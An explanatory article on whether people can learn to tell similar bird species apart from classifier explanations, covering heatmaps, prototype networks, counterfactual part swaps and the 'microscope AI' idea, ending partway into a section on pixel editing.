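# Using explanations of trained classifiers to learn new things, such as how to tell bird species apart

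## What does it mean to learn something from a classifier?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird. Researchers train these models on photographs that people have labelled, and the better ones can distinguish species that most people would take for the same bird. Computer scientists have developed methods for explaining what a classifier's decisions are based on. A person might use these methods to find out which differences between two species the model relies on, and then tell the species apart without it.

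The common tern and the Arctic tern are both pale grey seabirds with a black cap, a red bill and a forked tail, and a beginner who sees one on a beach has little chance of naming it. A network trained on enough labelled photographs can often name the bird in a new photograph, but the answer "Arctic tern" doesn't teach the beginner how to identify the next one. For that, the beginner needs to know how the two species differ. In the breeding season, the common tern's bill usually has a black tip, while the Arctic tern's is usually red to the end. Birdwatchers already use this difference. They call such a character a field mark, and taxonomists call it a diagnostic trait. Could someone who has never opened a field guide learn about the black tip from the network? And would the same procedure work for two species whose difference nobody has yet written down?

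Beginners can find some field marks without a model, just by studying labelled photographs. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses eye-tracking recordings of 25 people with no particular knowledge of ornithology. Each person looked at photographs of two similar species, searched for the differences, and then assigned a single photograph to one of the two. A model is useful for teaching only if it adds something to what people can learn from the photographs alone.

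### What is inside the model

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a network to identify birds, a program runs it on a labelled photograph, compares its output with the label, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the correct species more probable. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs. No one specifies that bills matter. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built", which is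 also true of bird classifiers.

When researchers have only a few dozen photographs per species, they rarely start from random weights. They adapt a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of pictures. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) describes the usual two phases. Researchers first freeze the body of the network and train only a new final layer on the bird labels, then unfreeze the rest and train everything at a lower learning rate. A good part of what a bird classifier computes therefore comes from earlier training on pictures of many subjects, including birds.

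Between the pixels and the species name lie the activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way for a given photograph. A list of them represents each small patch of the image, and the last layers condense these lists into a single list, *a*, for the whole picture. In a typical classifier the score of species *k* is a weighted sum of that list, and the scores then become probabilities:

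s_k = w_k · a + b_k

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here w_k is the list of weights for species *k* and b_k is a constant. Training makes −log p as small as possible for the correct species. For two species A and B the denominators cancel, which leaves

log(p_A / p_B) = (w_A − w_B) · a + (b_A − b_B)

This completely and exactly answers the question "why a common tern and not an Arctic tern?", but by itself it is useless to a birdwatcher because it consists of several hundred or more unnamed activations, each multiplied by the difference between two weights.

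People can understand what some of these numbers represent. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes how an image network called InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. One pathway detects heads that face left and another detects heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to either. He also describes detectors for places where fine texture meets a smooth area, which networks use to find the edges of objects. Olah had never heard anyone predict that these detectors would exist. This is some evidence that a network can contain a useful visual cue that nobody thought to look for, though a cue for edges is very different from a trait of an animal.

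Here, an explanation is any output meant to show a person what a model based its decision on. It may be a heatmap over the photograph, a set of example pictures, or a sentence. It may also be an altered photograph, such as one edited to remove the black tip from a tern's bill so that the model names a different tern species.

### The bird photographs

Much of the work on explaining species classifiers uses *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for photographs, and paid crowd workers to filter the results. Five workers also clicked on each of 15 body parts in every photograph, and the median of their clicks became the part's position.

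The collection also has a vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Belly colour has 15 options. A label consists of a part, a property and a value, such as "wing, colour, brown". Most of the answers for any one bird are no, so a program that always answered no would score well, as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) points out. High agreement with the attribute labels can therefore mean very little.

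Wah and colleagues chose birds for their collection of photographs because bird species are hard to classify. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert birdwatchers, while a single species can look quite different in flight and on a branch. In 2011 their baseline program named the right species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs, and in 17.3% when it was given the true positions of the body parts. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. Neural networks have since become far more accurate, and researchers now also use the collection to test explanations, as in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026).

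Wah and colleagues' collection of bird photographs has two limits as a source of new knowledge. First, its attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds, so birdwatchers already use all of them. A method that finds one of these attributes unprompted has only rediscovered it. This is a fair test of the method because the answer is known, but a trait missing from the list cannot count as a success. Second, Caltech, which hosts the collection, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have already processed pictures that researchers later use to test it on supposedly unfamiliar birds.

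### New to whom?

Any claim that people learned something from a model needs to specify in what sense it was new. A trait can be new to the learner, to field guides, or to science. The tern's black bill tip, for example, is new to a beginner but already in field guides. Each kind of novelty requires different evidence.

A test is enough to show whether a person has learned something from a classifier. People classify birds before and after studying explanations of the classifier, and they cannot see the explanations during the second round. A trait they learn this way counts even if experts already knew it.

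Field guides favour traits that can be seen through binoculars on a living bird, and they leave out others that museum specialists know well. A model might draw attention to a mark that works well in photographs and that no guide mentions, even though a technical description recorded it decades ago. This would be useful to birdwatchers, though not a scientific discovery. To confirm it, someone would have to check that the guides omit the mark, and birdwatchers would have to try it out.

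A difference is new to science if nobody has recorded it. Establishing that requires specialists who know the literature, and specimens identified by something other than their appearance. Cryptic species are the obvious place to search, because they look alike and biologists usually tell them apart by DNA. The DNA can provide the labels for the training photographs, so a model can learn a distinction that nobody has made by sight. If the model succeeds on new specimens, there is probably a visible difference, which researchers then need to identify.

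The choice of method also limits which of these is possible. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes confirmation from discovery. In confirmation, a researcher names a concept, such as "black bill tip", and checks whether the model uses it. In open-ended discovery, the method has to produce candidate features that nobody specified. A confirmation method can work very well and still never return a concept the researcher hadn't already named.

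### Four links from the model to the bird

Before a person can claim to have learned anything new about terns from a network, four things must be true: the network uses a real trait of the birds, the explanation shows that trait, people can perceive it, and it holds in specimens outside the collection used to train the network.

A common failure of the model itself is relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training photographs but is not a property of the species. For example, if most of the Arctic terns in a collection stand on bare northern rock, the model can identify them by the rock. Sharkey and colleagues mention a case in which image models identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. High accuracy on more photographs from the same source does not rule out a shortcut, because those photographs are likely to contain the same cue.

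An explanation can also misdescribe a good model, so it matters how faithful the explanation is, meaning how well it describes what the model really computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that heatmap methods can produce compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the computation, and that a network's activations may contain information that plays no part in its decision. If a heatmap highlights a tern's bill but the model doesn't use the bill, a beginner could still learn correctly that bills help to identify terns, but only by luck.

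To learn a trait from a classifier, a person must be able to perceive it, and that depends on who is looking. A classifier may rely on a slight difference in proportion, or on a statistical pattern in the plumage that spreads over the whole body and has no name. Even if the trait is real and the explanation is faithful to the classifier, a person looking at the bird may still be unable to see it.

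The terns also show why a trait needs testing on photographs outside the training set. Both species have dark bills in winter, so the black tip no longer separates them. A rule learned from a model trained only on summer photographs would be correct for those photographs but misleading in winter. A rule can also fail on young birds, other populations or photographs from other cameras.

Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model is at first a source of hypotheses about the outside world, because the model may represent things quite differently from whatever produced the data. Researchers then have to test those hypotheses with new datasets, experiments or measurements. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) says more bluntly that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. This is correct, but it matters less in ornithology than in many other fields, because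 once someone has described a visible trait in words, anyone with museum specimens can check it without the model.

### Microscope AI

The idea of training a model in order to look inside it also has a history in AI safety, where Chris Olah calls it "microscope AI". The best-known description is in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah but presents as his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. In this approach, researchers train a predictive model on a body of data and use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People then use those insights to guide their actions.

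Hubinger contrasts this with two more familiar designs: an agent, which takes actions in the world directly, and an oracle, or tool, which produces useful answers. A microscope is valuable for what people can find inside it, whatever its output. In his example, Google Translate is an oracle because it returns translations. The corresponding microscope would be an interface that gave a person access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. An app that names birds is likewise an oracle, and the beginner on the beach may well have one already.

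The motive is safety. Hubinger reports Olah's complaint that people who worry about AI seem to have accepted that someone has to build agents, despite the dangers, because agents look more competitive. No law of nature requires anyone to build them. If people could extract a model's knowledge and act on it themselves, they might get much of the benefit without handing decisions to a machine.

Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive, and in Hubinger's account they rank last in importance among four ways interpretability could help, with auditing models for faults first. The remaining hope is that the field might turn away from agents, or that a coalition with a long lead over its rivals could keep using microscopes for a while. These doubts matter a great deal for the safety plan but much less for the study of birds, where a slow way to find a correct trait is still worth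 using.

His confidence that there is something to find rests on the stronger claim that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. Hubinger quotes this claim from one of Olah's earlier essays. The example of the fish and the fingers shows its limit. Someone who discovers the fingers has learned something about the data, that fishermen like to pose with their catch, but nothing about fish.

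In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that ImageNet models were better than he was at recognising different kinds of dogs, and that with effort people can look at such models and make themselves smarter. He said he had already learned from them about "silly things, like how to classify dogs". He was reporting his own progress rather than measuring it, and dog breeders already knew what he learned. Still, his account suggests that someone with unusual skill at reading networks can learn from them at least sometimes.

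By 2025 the idea had become a stated aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues list extracting latent knowledge from AI systems "so we can better model the world" among the field's goals. They use "microscope AI" to mean training a network to model a data set and then interpreting it to gain insight into the predictors it has found, some of which may be new. The term "predictors" also covers any shortcuts the network has learned.

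Sharkey and colleagues expect new knowledge from classifiers because an AI that outperforms human-designed tools in some science probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. For species identification, this inference is weaker than it sounds, because a network can beat a birdwatcher by weighing twenty familiar traits more consistently or by using cues in the image background. Higher accuracy is a good reason to look inside the model, but it does not show whether the model has found an unknown trait. Somebody also has to recognise that a pattern is new, which according to Sharkey and colleagues takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself. They add that few scientific fields have people who combine all three.

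## How do heatmaps and prototypes show what the model looks at?

*How Do You Tell a Blackbird from a Crow?* (Berg and Belhumeur, 2013) was an early attempt to extract field marks from classifiers. It describes a program that generates a visual field guide from the Caltech-UCSD bird photographs, with a page for each pair of similar species. The program uses models much simpler than today's neural networks, so the procedure is easy to follow.

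Each of these small classifiers compares two species at one body part. To build one, the program rotates and scales every training photograph of the two species so that two labelled parts, such as the beak and the back, line up across the photographs. It crops each photograph around these parts, divides the crop into square tiles, and records either the colours or the edge directions in each tile. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each measurement. The program discards tiles with low weights and retrains on the remaining tiles around the part of interest. If a colour classifier separates two species well and its large weights lie around the beak, a person can conclude that the beaks differ in colour.

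For any pair of species there are 264 candidate classifiers, covering 12 body parts and both kinds of measurement. The program ranks them by

d_f = (μ2 − μ1)² / (σ1 σ2)

where μ1 and μ2 are the average outputs of candidate *f* on the two species, and σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations. A candidate ranks high if the two averages are far apart compared with the variation within each species. The program then picks one photograph of each species to illustrate the winning candidate. It prefers pairs that show the difference clearly without being extreme, and in which the birds have similar poses and otherwise look as alike as possible. Finally, it draws an ellipse around the tiles that matter.

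Many of the resulting marks match those in printed guides. Berg and Belhumeur mention the dark feathers below and behind the Kentucky warbler's eye, the Canada warbler's black necklace and the yellow-breasted chat's white spectacles, all of which are in the *Sibley Guide*. Rediscovering them was a success for a program that had no list of field marks. But it did have the positions of the body parts, so it could only find differences in colour or edge pattern at places that people had already labelled. Its main advantage over a printed guide is coverage, because 200 species make 19,900 pairs, too many for any author to write up.

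### Grad-CAM

A neural network can learn to identify birds without labelled body parts, so researchers have to infer from its activations which parts mattered. The most common kind of explanation is the attribution map, a heatmap that scores each region of a photograph by how much it contributed to the prediction. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used way to compute one.

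Grad-CAM starts from a late layer of the network that still preserves the layout of the photograph. The layer consists of many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they discuss, that holds the activations of a single detector at every position in the picture. The calculation has two steps:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k )

Here *c* is the species, and y^c is its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. A^k is feature map *k*, A^k_ij is its activation in row *i* and column *j*, and Z is the number of cells in each map. The derivative ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij measures how fast the score would rise if that activation increased slightly. Averaging the derivatives over all the cells gives α_k^c, the importance of feature map *k* for species *c*. The second step multiplies each feature map by its importance and adds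 them up, and ReLU replaces any negative total with zero. The result, L^c, is a grid that a program can enlarge and lay over the photograph.

Suppose that one feature map responds to a dark tip on a red bill. It raises the common tern's score, so its importance for that species, α_k^c, is positive, and the heatmap is bright at the tip of the bill. In networks that average their last feature maps and then apply a single layer of weights, α_k^c is the weight that connects feature map *k* to species *c*, up to a constant factor. In these networks, the heatmap shows only the places in the photograph that raised the species' score.

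Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. This makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but with two similar birds it discards useful evidence, such as a black bill tip, which counts against the Arctic tern. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative values, so their maps show evidence for and against a class. They tested the method on general image collections, not on sets of similar species.

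### Why the heatmap covers the whole bird

Grad-CAM shows what raised one species' score, but most of the same features also raise the scores of similar species. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem with the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. The blue body is evidence for both species, so the network has similar weights for them. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the heatmaps for the two species are nearly identical and mainly highlight the body. The "blue grosbeak" heatmap would therefore teach a beginner that the bird is blue, but not how to tell it from a grandala.

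Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, bring the second species into the calculation. The user chooses a counter class, the B in "why A and not B?", and the program computes what they call a discriminant map:

d = a(predicted class) × complement of a(counter class) × a(confidence)

Each *a* is an attribution map, and the program multiplies the three factors region by region. The complement is the largest value in the counter class's map minus the region's value, so it is high where the photograph contains little evidence for the counter class. The last factor is an attribution map for the classifier's confidence, which can simply be the probability of its top answer. Wang and Vasconcelos include it because the other two maps are usually too blurred to isolate a small part when the species are similar.

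An example with three regions and invented values shows the effect:

| Region | Predicted class | Counter class | Complement | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
| Belly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.016 |

An ordinary heatmap for the predicted class would highlight the throat and the belly equally. The discriminant map highlights only the throat, because the belly is equally good evidence for the counter class.

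The formula can also miss a difference between the two species, because it always scores the region that most supports the counter class as zero. In a photograph of an Arctic tern, the red bill might well be the strongest evidence for a common tern. The map would then suppress the bill, which is where a beginner needs to look.

A full SCOUT explanation consists of two photographs, one of each species. The program computes a second map with the roles of the species reversed, so each picture shows what is specific to its species. For the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross, the maps mark the throat and the bill on both birds. A person can see that the Laysan has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty's are both black. Wang and Vasconcelos also tried such pairs on human learners.

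### Scoring the maps against annotated parts

To check whether SCOUT highlights the right places, Wang and Vasconcelos used the part positions and attribute labels that come with the Caltech-UCSD photographs. For each species, they calculated how often each body part has each attribute value, such as how often the eyes are red, blue or grey. They then measured how much these distributions differ between each pair of species, and counted the largest 80% of differences across all parts and pairs as real. Precision is the share of highlighted parts that really differ, and recall is the share of differing parts that the map highlights.

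Tests of SCOUT used two kinds of simulated users. Beginners picked the counter class (the class to compare against) at random, while advanced users picked a plausible mistake, taken from a weaker network's answer. With the VGG16 network, SCOUT's precision was 0.84 for beginners and 0.64 for advanced users, compared with 0.76 and 0.56 for an earlier method that searches exhaustively for matching features in two photographs. With ResNet-50, SCOUT scored 0.81 and 0.60, and the earlier method 0.77 and 0.57. SCOUT's recall was only 0.05 to 0.16, but the highlighted regions covered just 0.5% or 2% of the photograph and could hardly contain many parts.

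The beginner scores are less impressive than they look because 80% of the combinations count as real differences, so a region that landed on a random body part would be correct about four times in five. The advanced scores are more informative because similar species differ in fewer parts. More than a third of the parts highlighted for advanced users were wrong. Discriminant maps still clearly outperformed ordinary attribution maps, and by a wider margin for advanced users than for beginners. Comparing with a second species therefore helps most when the species are similar, which is when a learner needs it, but a single map is not reliable enough to use without checking other photographs.

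Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect with a smaller change to Grad-CAM. They replace the score y^c with y^c − γ y^b, where *b* is a similar species and γ sets how much of its score to subtract. The importance of each feature map then becomes α_k^c − γ α_k^b. A feature map that detects blue plumage has similar importance for the blue grosbeak and the grandala, so it largely cancels out, while one that detects wing colour does not. With γ = 1, this is the same subtraction of weights used to explain why a bird is classified as a common tern and not an Arctic tern, but mapped across the photograph. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 by default and combine comparisons with the three most similar species.

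The highlighted region now depends on which species the bird is compared with, as in a good field guide. On an Andean siskin, plain Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest, but the similar species also have yellow parts. The highlight moves to the wing when the siskin is compared with the Patagonian sierra finch, to the head with the canary, and to the back with the bananaquit.

The measured gains are modest. Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels that the heatmap scored highest and measured how much more the probability of the correct species fell than that of its closest rival. On the Caltech-UCSD birds, the gap was 0.101 for Grad-CAM and 0.112 for their version. This test favours their method, which is designed to find pixels that separate the two species. On a more common test, which tracks only the probability of the correct species, the two methods scored almost the same.

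### Prototypes

Even a precise heatmap doesn't give the viewer anything to compare the highlighted part with. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training photographs.

ProtoPNet divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each represented by a list of activations. It also stores ten prototypes for every species, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype *p*, it finds the closest patch *z* in the new photograph and computes

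similarity = log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when they are identical. The similarity is close to zero for a distant patch and rises steeply as the distance shrinks. The score of a species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two sparrow species that are hard to tell apart. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 3.954, and the best match for the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. Ignoring ε in the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31, so the bird's head is much closer to the first prototype.

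During training, the program moves patches towards the prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype has a picture that a person can look at. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the explanation shows the bird's head next to a stored woodpecker head, with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing next to a stored wing, with a score of 4.392.

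Unlike a heatmap, a prototype lets the learner compare the two heads and look for what they have in common. The network also computes its answer from the similarity scores, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs the reasons afterwards, and such reconstructions can vary with the method used. The network with prototypes is at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without them.

But images that a network treats as similar may not look similar to people. The network may match two birds' heads because of their colour, their shape or the lighting, and the pair of pictures doesn't show which. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this with a method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes after training.

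### Newer models for similar species

Prototypes also tend to be redundant. If several of a species' ten prototypes show its head, the learner finds out little about the rest of the bird. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by grouping patches by their activations in a large general-purpose vision model, which yields a set of distinct parts for each class.

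Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-CAM*, dispense with stored patches. They use a vision transformer, a network that combines information from different patches according to numbers called attention weights. To a transformer that others have already trained, they add one learned list of numbers for each species, called a prompt. In simplified form, the score of species *c* changes as follows:

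ordinary classifier: s_c = Σ_j u_j (w_c · v_j)

Prompt-CAM: s_c = Σ_j u_j^c (w · v_j)

Here v_j is the list of activations for patch *j*, *u* stands for the attention weights and *w* for the weights of the final layer. The ordinary classifier has the same attention weights for all species but separate final weights for each. Prompt-CAM does the reverse, so two species can only receive different scores if their prompts give different attention to the patches. The distinction between species must therefore appear in the attention map. The user can also enter only two prompts, to compare one species with a single rival. The model then needs the eye to separate Brewer's blackbird from its closest lookalike, but not from less similar species.

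Accuracy on the Caltech-UCSD birds fell from 78.6% with an ordinary final layer to 71.9%. Many of the additional errors involve photographs that barely show the species' distinguishing trait, such as one of a grosbeak whose red breast is hidden. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the ordinary classifier classifies these photographs correctly from body shape and background. The lower accuracy is a reasonable tradeoff for someone who wants to learn field marks.

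Chowdhury and colleagues also gave people written lists of traits identified by experts and asked which ones they could find in the heatmaps. People found 60.49% of the traits in Prompt-CAM's maps, compared with 39.14% and 30.39% for two prototype networks. The maps therefore often fall on the right places, but the list told participants what to look for, and a beginner without it might not have named the same traits. *CARE* (2026) builds on this approach by training the attention maps to be more compact and overlap less.

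*What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) looks for traits shared by groups of related species. Its network, HComP-Net, learns prototypes at every fork of the evolutionary tree of 190 bird species. A prototype should appear in all the species on one branch and in none on the other. Earlier hierarchical networks often failed at this. They might characterise the cat family by a lion's mane and a bobcat's spots, which together identify both animals, though the two share neither trait. HComP-Net penalises prototypes that only some of a branch's species share during training, and flags those that remain.

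To test consistency, Manogaran and colleagues measured how often a prototype fell on the same body part in different photographs and species. The average score was 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.14 for the earlier hierarchical network. HComP-Net identified the correct species in 70.0% of photographs, while a modern network without prototypes did so in 84.2%. For the western grebe, the prototypes fall on the neck when the comparison is with distant relatives, then around the eye as the comparison narrows, and finally on the bill when it is with the horned grebe.

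Prototypes can also have a flexible shape. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) defines a prototype as a set of 4 to 12 small parts that need not be adjacent. If a gazelle stands in profile and only one horn is visible, the model can leave the part that represents the other horn out of the comparison instead of matching it to a piece of background. The model classifies sex rather than species, but the visual problem is similar. On photographs from cameras not used in training, it performed about as well as an unconstrained classifier. The strongest prototypes fell on the horns, neck and body, which wildlife managers already use to tell the sexes apart.

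The networks in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) identify insects using prototypes for both images and genetic sequences. Some of the image prototypes appear to show spiny legs or a black, hairy head.

### A place is not yet a trait

All these methods mark a place on the animal, but a person still has to work out what is distinctive about it. A heatmap on a tern's bill could reflect a difference in length, thickness, base colour or tip colour. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of Grad-CAM, whose map easily locates a cat but does not make clear why the network calls it a tiger cat. Berg and Belhumeur's older field guide is more informative in this respect, because each of its classifiers measures either colour or edges, so the selected classifier at least shows which kind of difference to look for.

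Zhang and colleagues use a model that links pictures with text to compute one heatmap for the difference between two species and another for a phrase such as "red epaulets". If the two maps overlap, the classifier is probably using that trait. Because someone has to propose the phrase first, this method can confirm a suspected trait but not discover a new one.

Manogaran and colleagues point out that the descriptions of traits in their figures are human interpretations. One prototype falls on the heads of two pelican species, and they suggest that it captures the white crown. Another falls on the dorsal fin of two fish species, and they think it may represent both pigmentation and structure. Anyone directed to the albatrosses' throats can see that one is white and the other black. But the heatmap of the fin would look the same whether the network relied on the pigmentation, the structure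 or both.

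## How does altering an image reveal the difference between two species?

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in a photograph for the model to predict a different class. For a photograph of a fish, it might show the same fish with a fin of another colour, so the viewer learns that the colour mattered, whereas a heatmap would only mark the fin.

Counterfactuals suit species identification because people rarely have to choose among 200 species at once. Someone who sees a pale grey seabird with a black cap has already ruled out most of them, and wants to know why it is a common tern and not an Arctic tern. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that people who ask for an explanation generally have such an alternative in mind, even if they don't mention it. A counterfactual also resembles a field guide entry, such as "without the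 black tip on its bill, this bird would pass for an Arctic tern".

### Swapping parts of two photographs

Goyal and colleagues' method uses two photographs. The query shows the bird whose classification a person wants to understand, and the counter image is a photograph that the network assigns to the counter class. A program looks for the smallest number of pieces it can copy from the counter image into the query to change the network's answer.

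The program first splits the trained network into two parts. The feature extractor, *f*, turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each holding a list of activations. The decision part, *g*, takes the grid and computes a log-probability for every species. In the bird experiments the grid had 7 by 7 cells with 512 activations each, and the whole network identified 79.4% of the test photographs correctly. All the editing happens in the grid:

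f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here I is the query, I′ is the counter image and I* is the altered query. The list *a* has one entry per cell, which is 1 if the program replaces that cell and 0 otherwise. The matrix P rearranges the cells of the counter image, so that a bill in the top left corner of one photograph can replace a bill on the right of the other. The symbol ∘ means multiplication cell by cell. The program searches for the *a* with the fewest ones for which *g* predicts the counter class. If it didn't have to keep the number of swaps small, it could replace all 49 cells, which would turn the query into the counter image without explaining how the two species differ.

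Finding the true minimum is slow. There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps, but about 2.8 million ways to make two at once. The program therefore searches greedily:

1. It tries every single swap and runs *g* on each edited grid.
2. It keeps the swap that most increases the log-probability of the counter class.
3. It repeats the search on the edited grid, leaving out the swaps it has already made, until the counter class scores higher than the original class.

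This took one to two seconds per photograph. The greedy search can miss pairs of cells that matter only in combination, so it may make more swaps than necessary. A variant that replaces the search with gradient descent reached the same solution in about 80% of cases.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the method with photographs of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant. The best single swap replaces the auklet's bill with the cormorant's. The user sees the two photographs side by side, with a box around each bill, and learns that the network would give the cormorant a higher probability if the auklet's bill looked like the cormorant's. One swap usually only shifts the probabilities, and changing the network's answer takes several.

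The altered bird exists only as a grid of activations. Goyal and colleagues paste the region from the second photograph onto the first so that people can see the change, but the network never processes this composite. The learner still has to compare the two boxes and decide whether the bill differs in colour or shape. This is easier than interpreting a single heatmap, because the second box shows an example from the other species.

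### Testing the swaps

A useful field mark depends much more on which two species a person is comparing than on which photographs they use. Goyal and colleagues tested this by keeping the query fixed and changing the counter image. When the new counter image showed the same species, the program picked the same cell of the query 78% of the time. When it showed a different species, agreement fell to 42%. Two random choices among 49 cells would agree about 2% of the time, so even 42% is high, presumably because some parts of a bird distinguish it from many other species.

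As expected, changing the answer to a species with similar attributes took fewer swaps (5.3 on average) than changing it to a randomly chosen species (7.4). The selected cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, which suggests that this network did not rely mainly on the background. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each cell's activations in a late layer also reflect its surroundings.

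The method can also reveal a field mark when the network misidentifies a bird. In one case, the network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red patch on its wing was hard to see. The program was given a photograph of the correct species as the counter image, and it copied the red patch from that photograph into the original. Someone who didn't know about the patch could learn about it this way.

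The program often swaps body parts that don't match. About 75% of the cells it selected in the query and 80% of those in the counter image were near an annotated body part, but the two cells were near the same part only 20% of the time. In one failure, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

### Replacing a bill with a bill

Swapping a head for legs may well change the network's answer, but a birdwatcher can do nothing with it. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore add a second condition, that both cells should show the same part of the bird. A separate network judges this. For cell *i* of the query and cell *j* of the counter image, with activations u_i and u′_j in that network, the program computes

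match(i, j) = exp(u_i · u′_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · u′_k / τ)

where τ sets how strongly the formula favours the closest match. It then chooses the swap with the highest value of

log p(counter class) + λ log match(i, j)

with λ = 0.4. The bird classifier itself turned out to be a poor judge of matching parts, because its training pushes different kinds of bill apart. When Vandenhende and colleagues used its activations for the matching, 10.1% of swaps joined the same part. With a general network trained without any labels the figure was 22.0%, almost the same as with a detector trained on the annotated body parts.

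They also let the program take cells from several photographs of the counter class, since any one photograph may hide the part that matters. The effects on the Caltech-UCSD birds were as follows:

| Version | Swaps that join the same part | Swaps needed to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With part matching | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several counter images | 13.8% | 3.5 |
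| With both | 35.3% | 3.9 |

Part matching on its own makes the explanations longer, so the fewest swaps that change the classifier's answer evidently do not always make a comparison that a person would recognise. The extra photographs more than offset this increase, and the version with both changes needs fewer swaps than the original method. The explanations remain faithful to the classifier because the second network only influences which swaps are chosen, and the classifier alone determines how each swap affects the answer. Still, about two thirds of the swaps in the final version do not join the same annotated part.

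Vandenhende and colleagues also describe the swaps in words. One swap between a sacred kingfisher and a stork-billed kingfisher changes the colour of both the bill and the forehead. Their program compares the classifier's weights with those of detectors for 77 known attributes, and ranks bill colour as the most important. In 74.5% of cases, the attribute it ranked first does separate the two species. It cannot name a trait outside those 77.

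*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) describes a more recent version, which uses a program to outline the animal and allows swaps only inside the outline. It also starts with the cells that contributed most to the original answer. The gain on birds is small. With a ResNet-50 network, the average number of swaps fell from 3.2 to 3.0, but the share of swaps that joined the same part also fell, from 30.2% to 29.1%.

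The outline also has a drawback. If a classifier identifies terns by the rock they stand on, the original method can reveal this by swapping the rock. Zhang, Yin and Lee's version never swaps the rock, so it will return some part of the bird instead. A learner would get a tidier explanation but would not find out that the classifier relies on the rock.

### Why changing pixels freely produces noise

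Cell swapping never produces a picture of the altered bird. Adjusting the photograph's pixels directly can nearly always make the classifier name the other species, but the resulting picture is almost always useless for showing how the two species differ.

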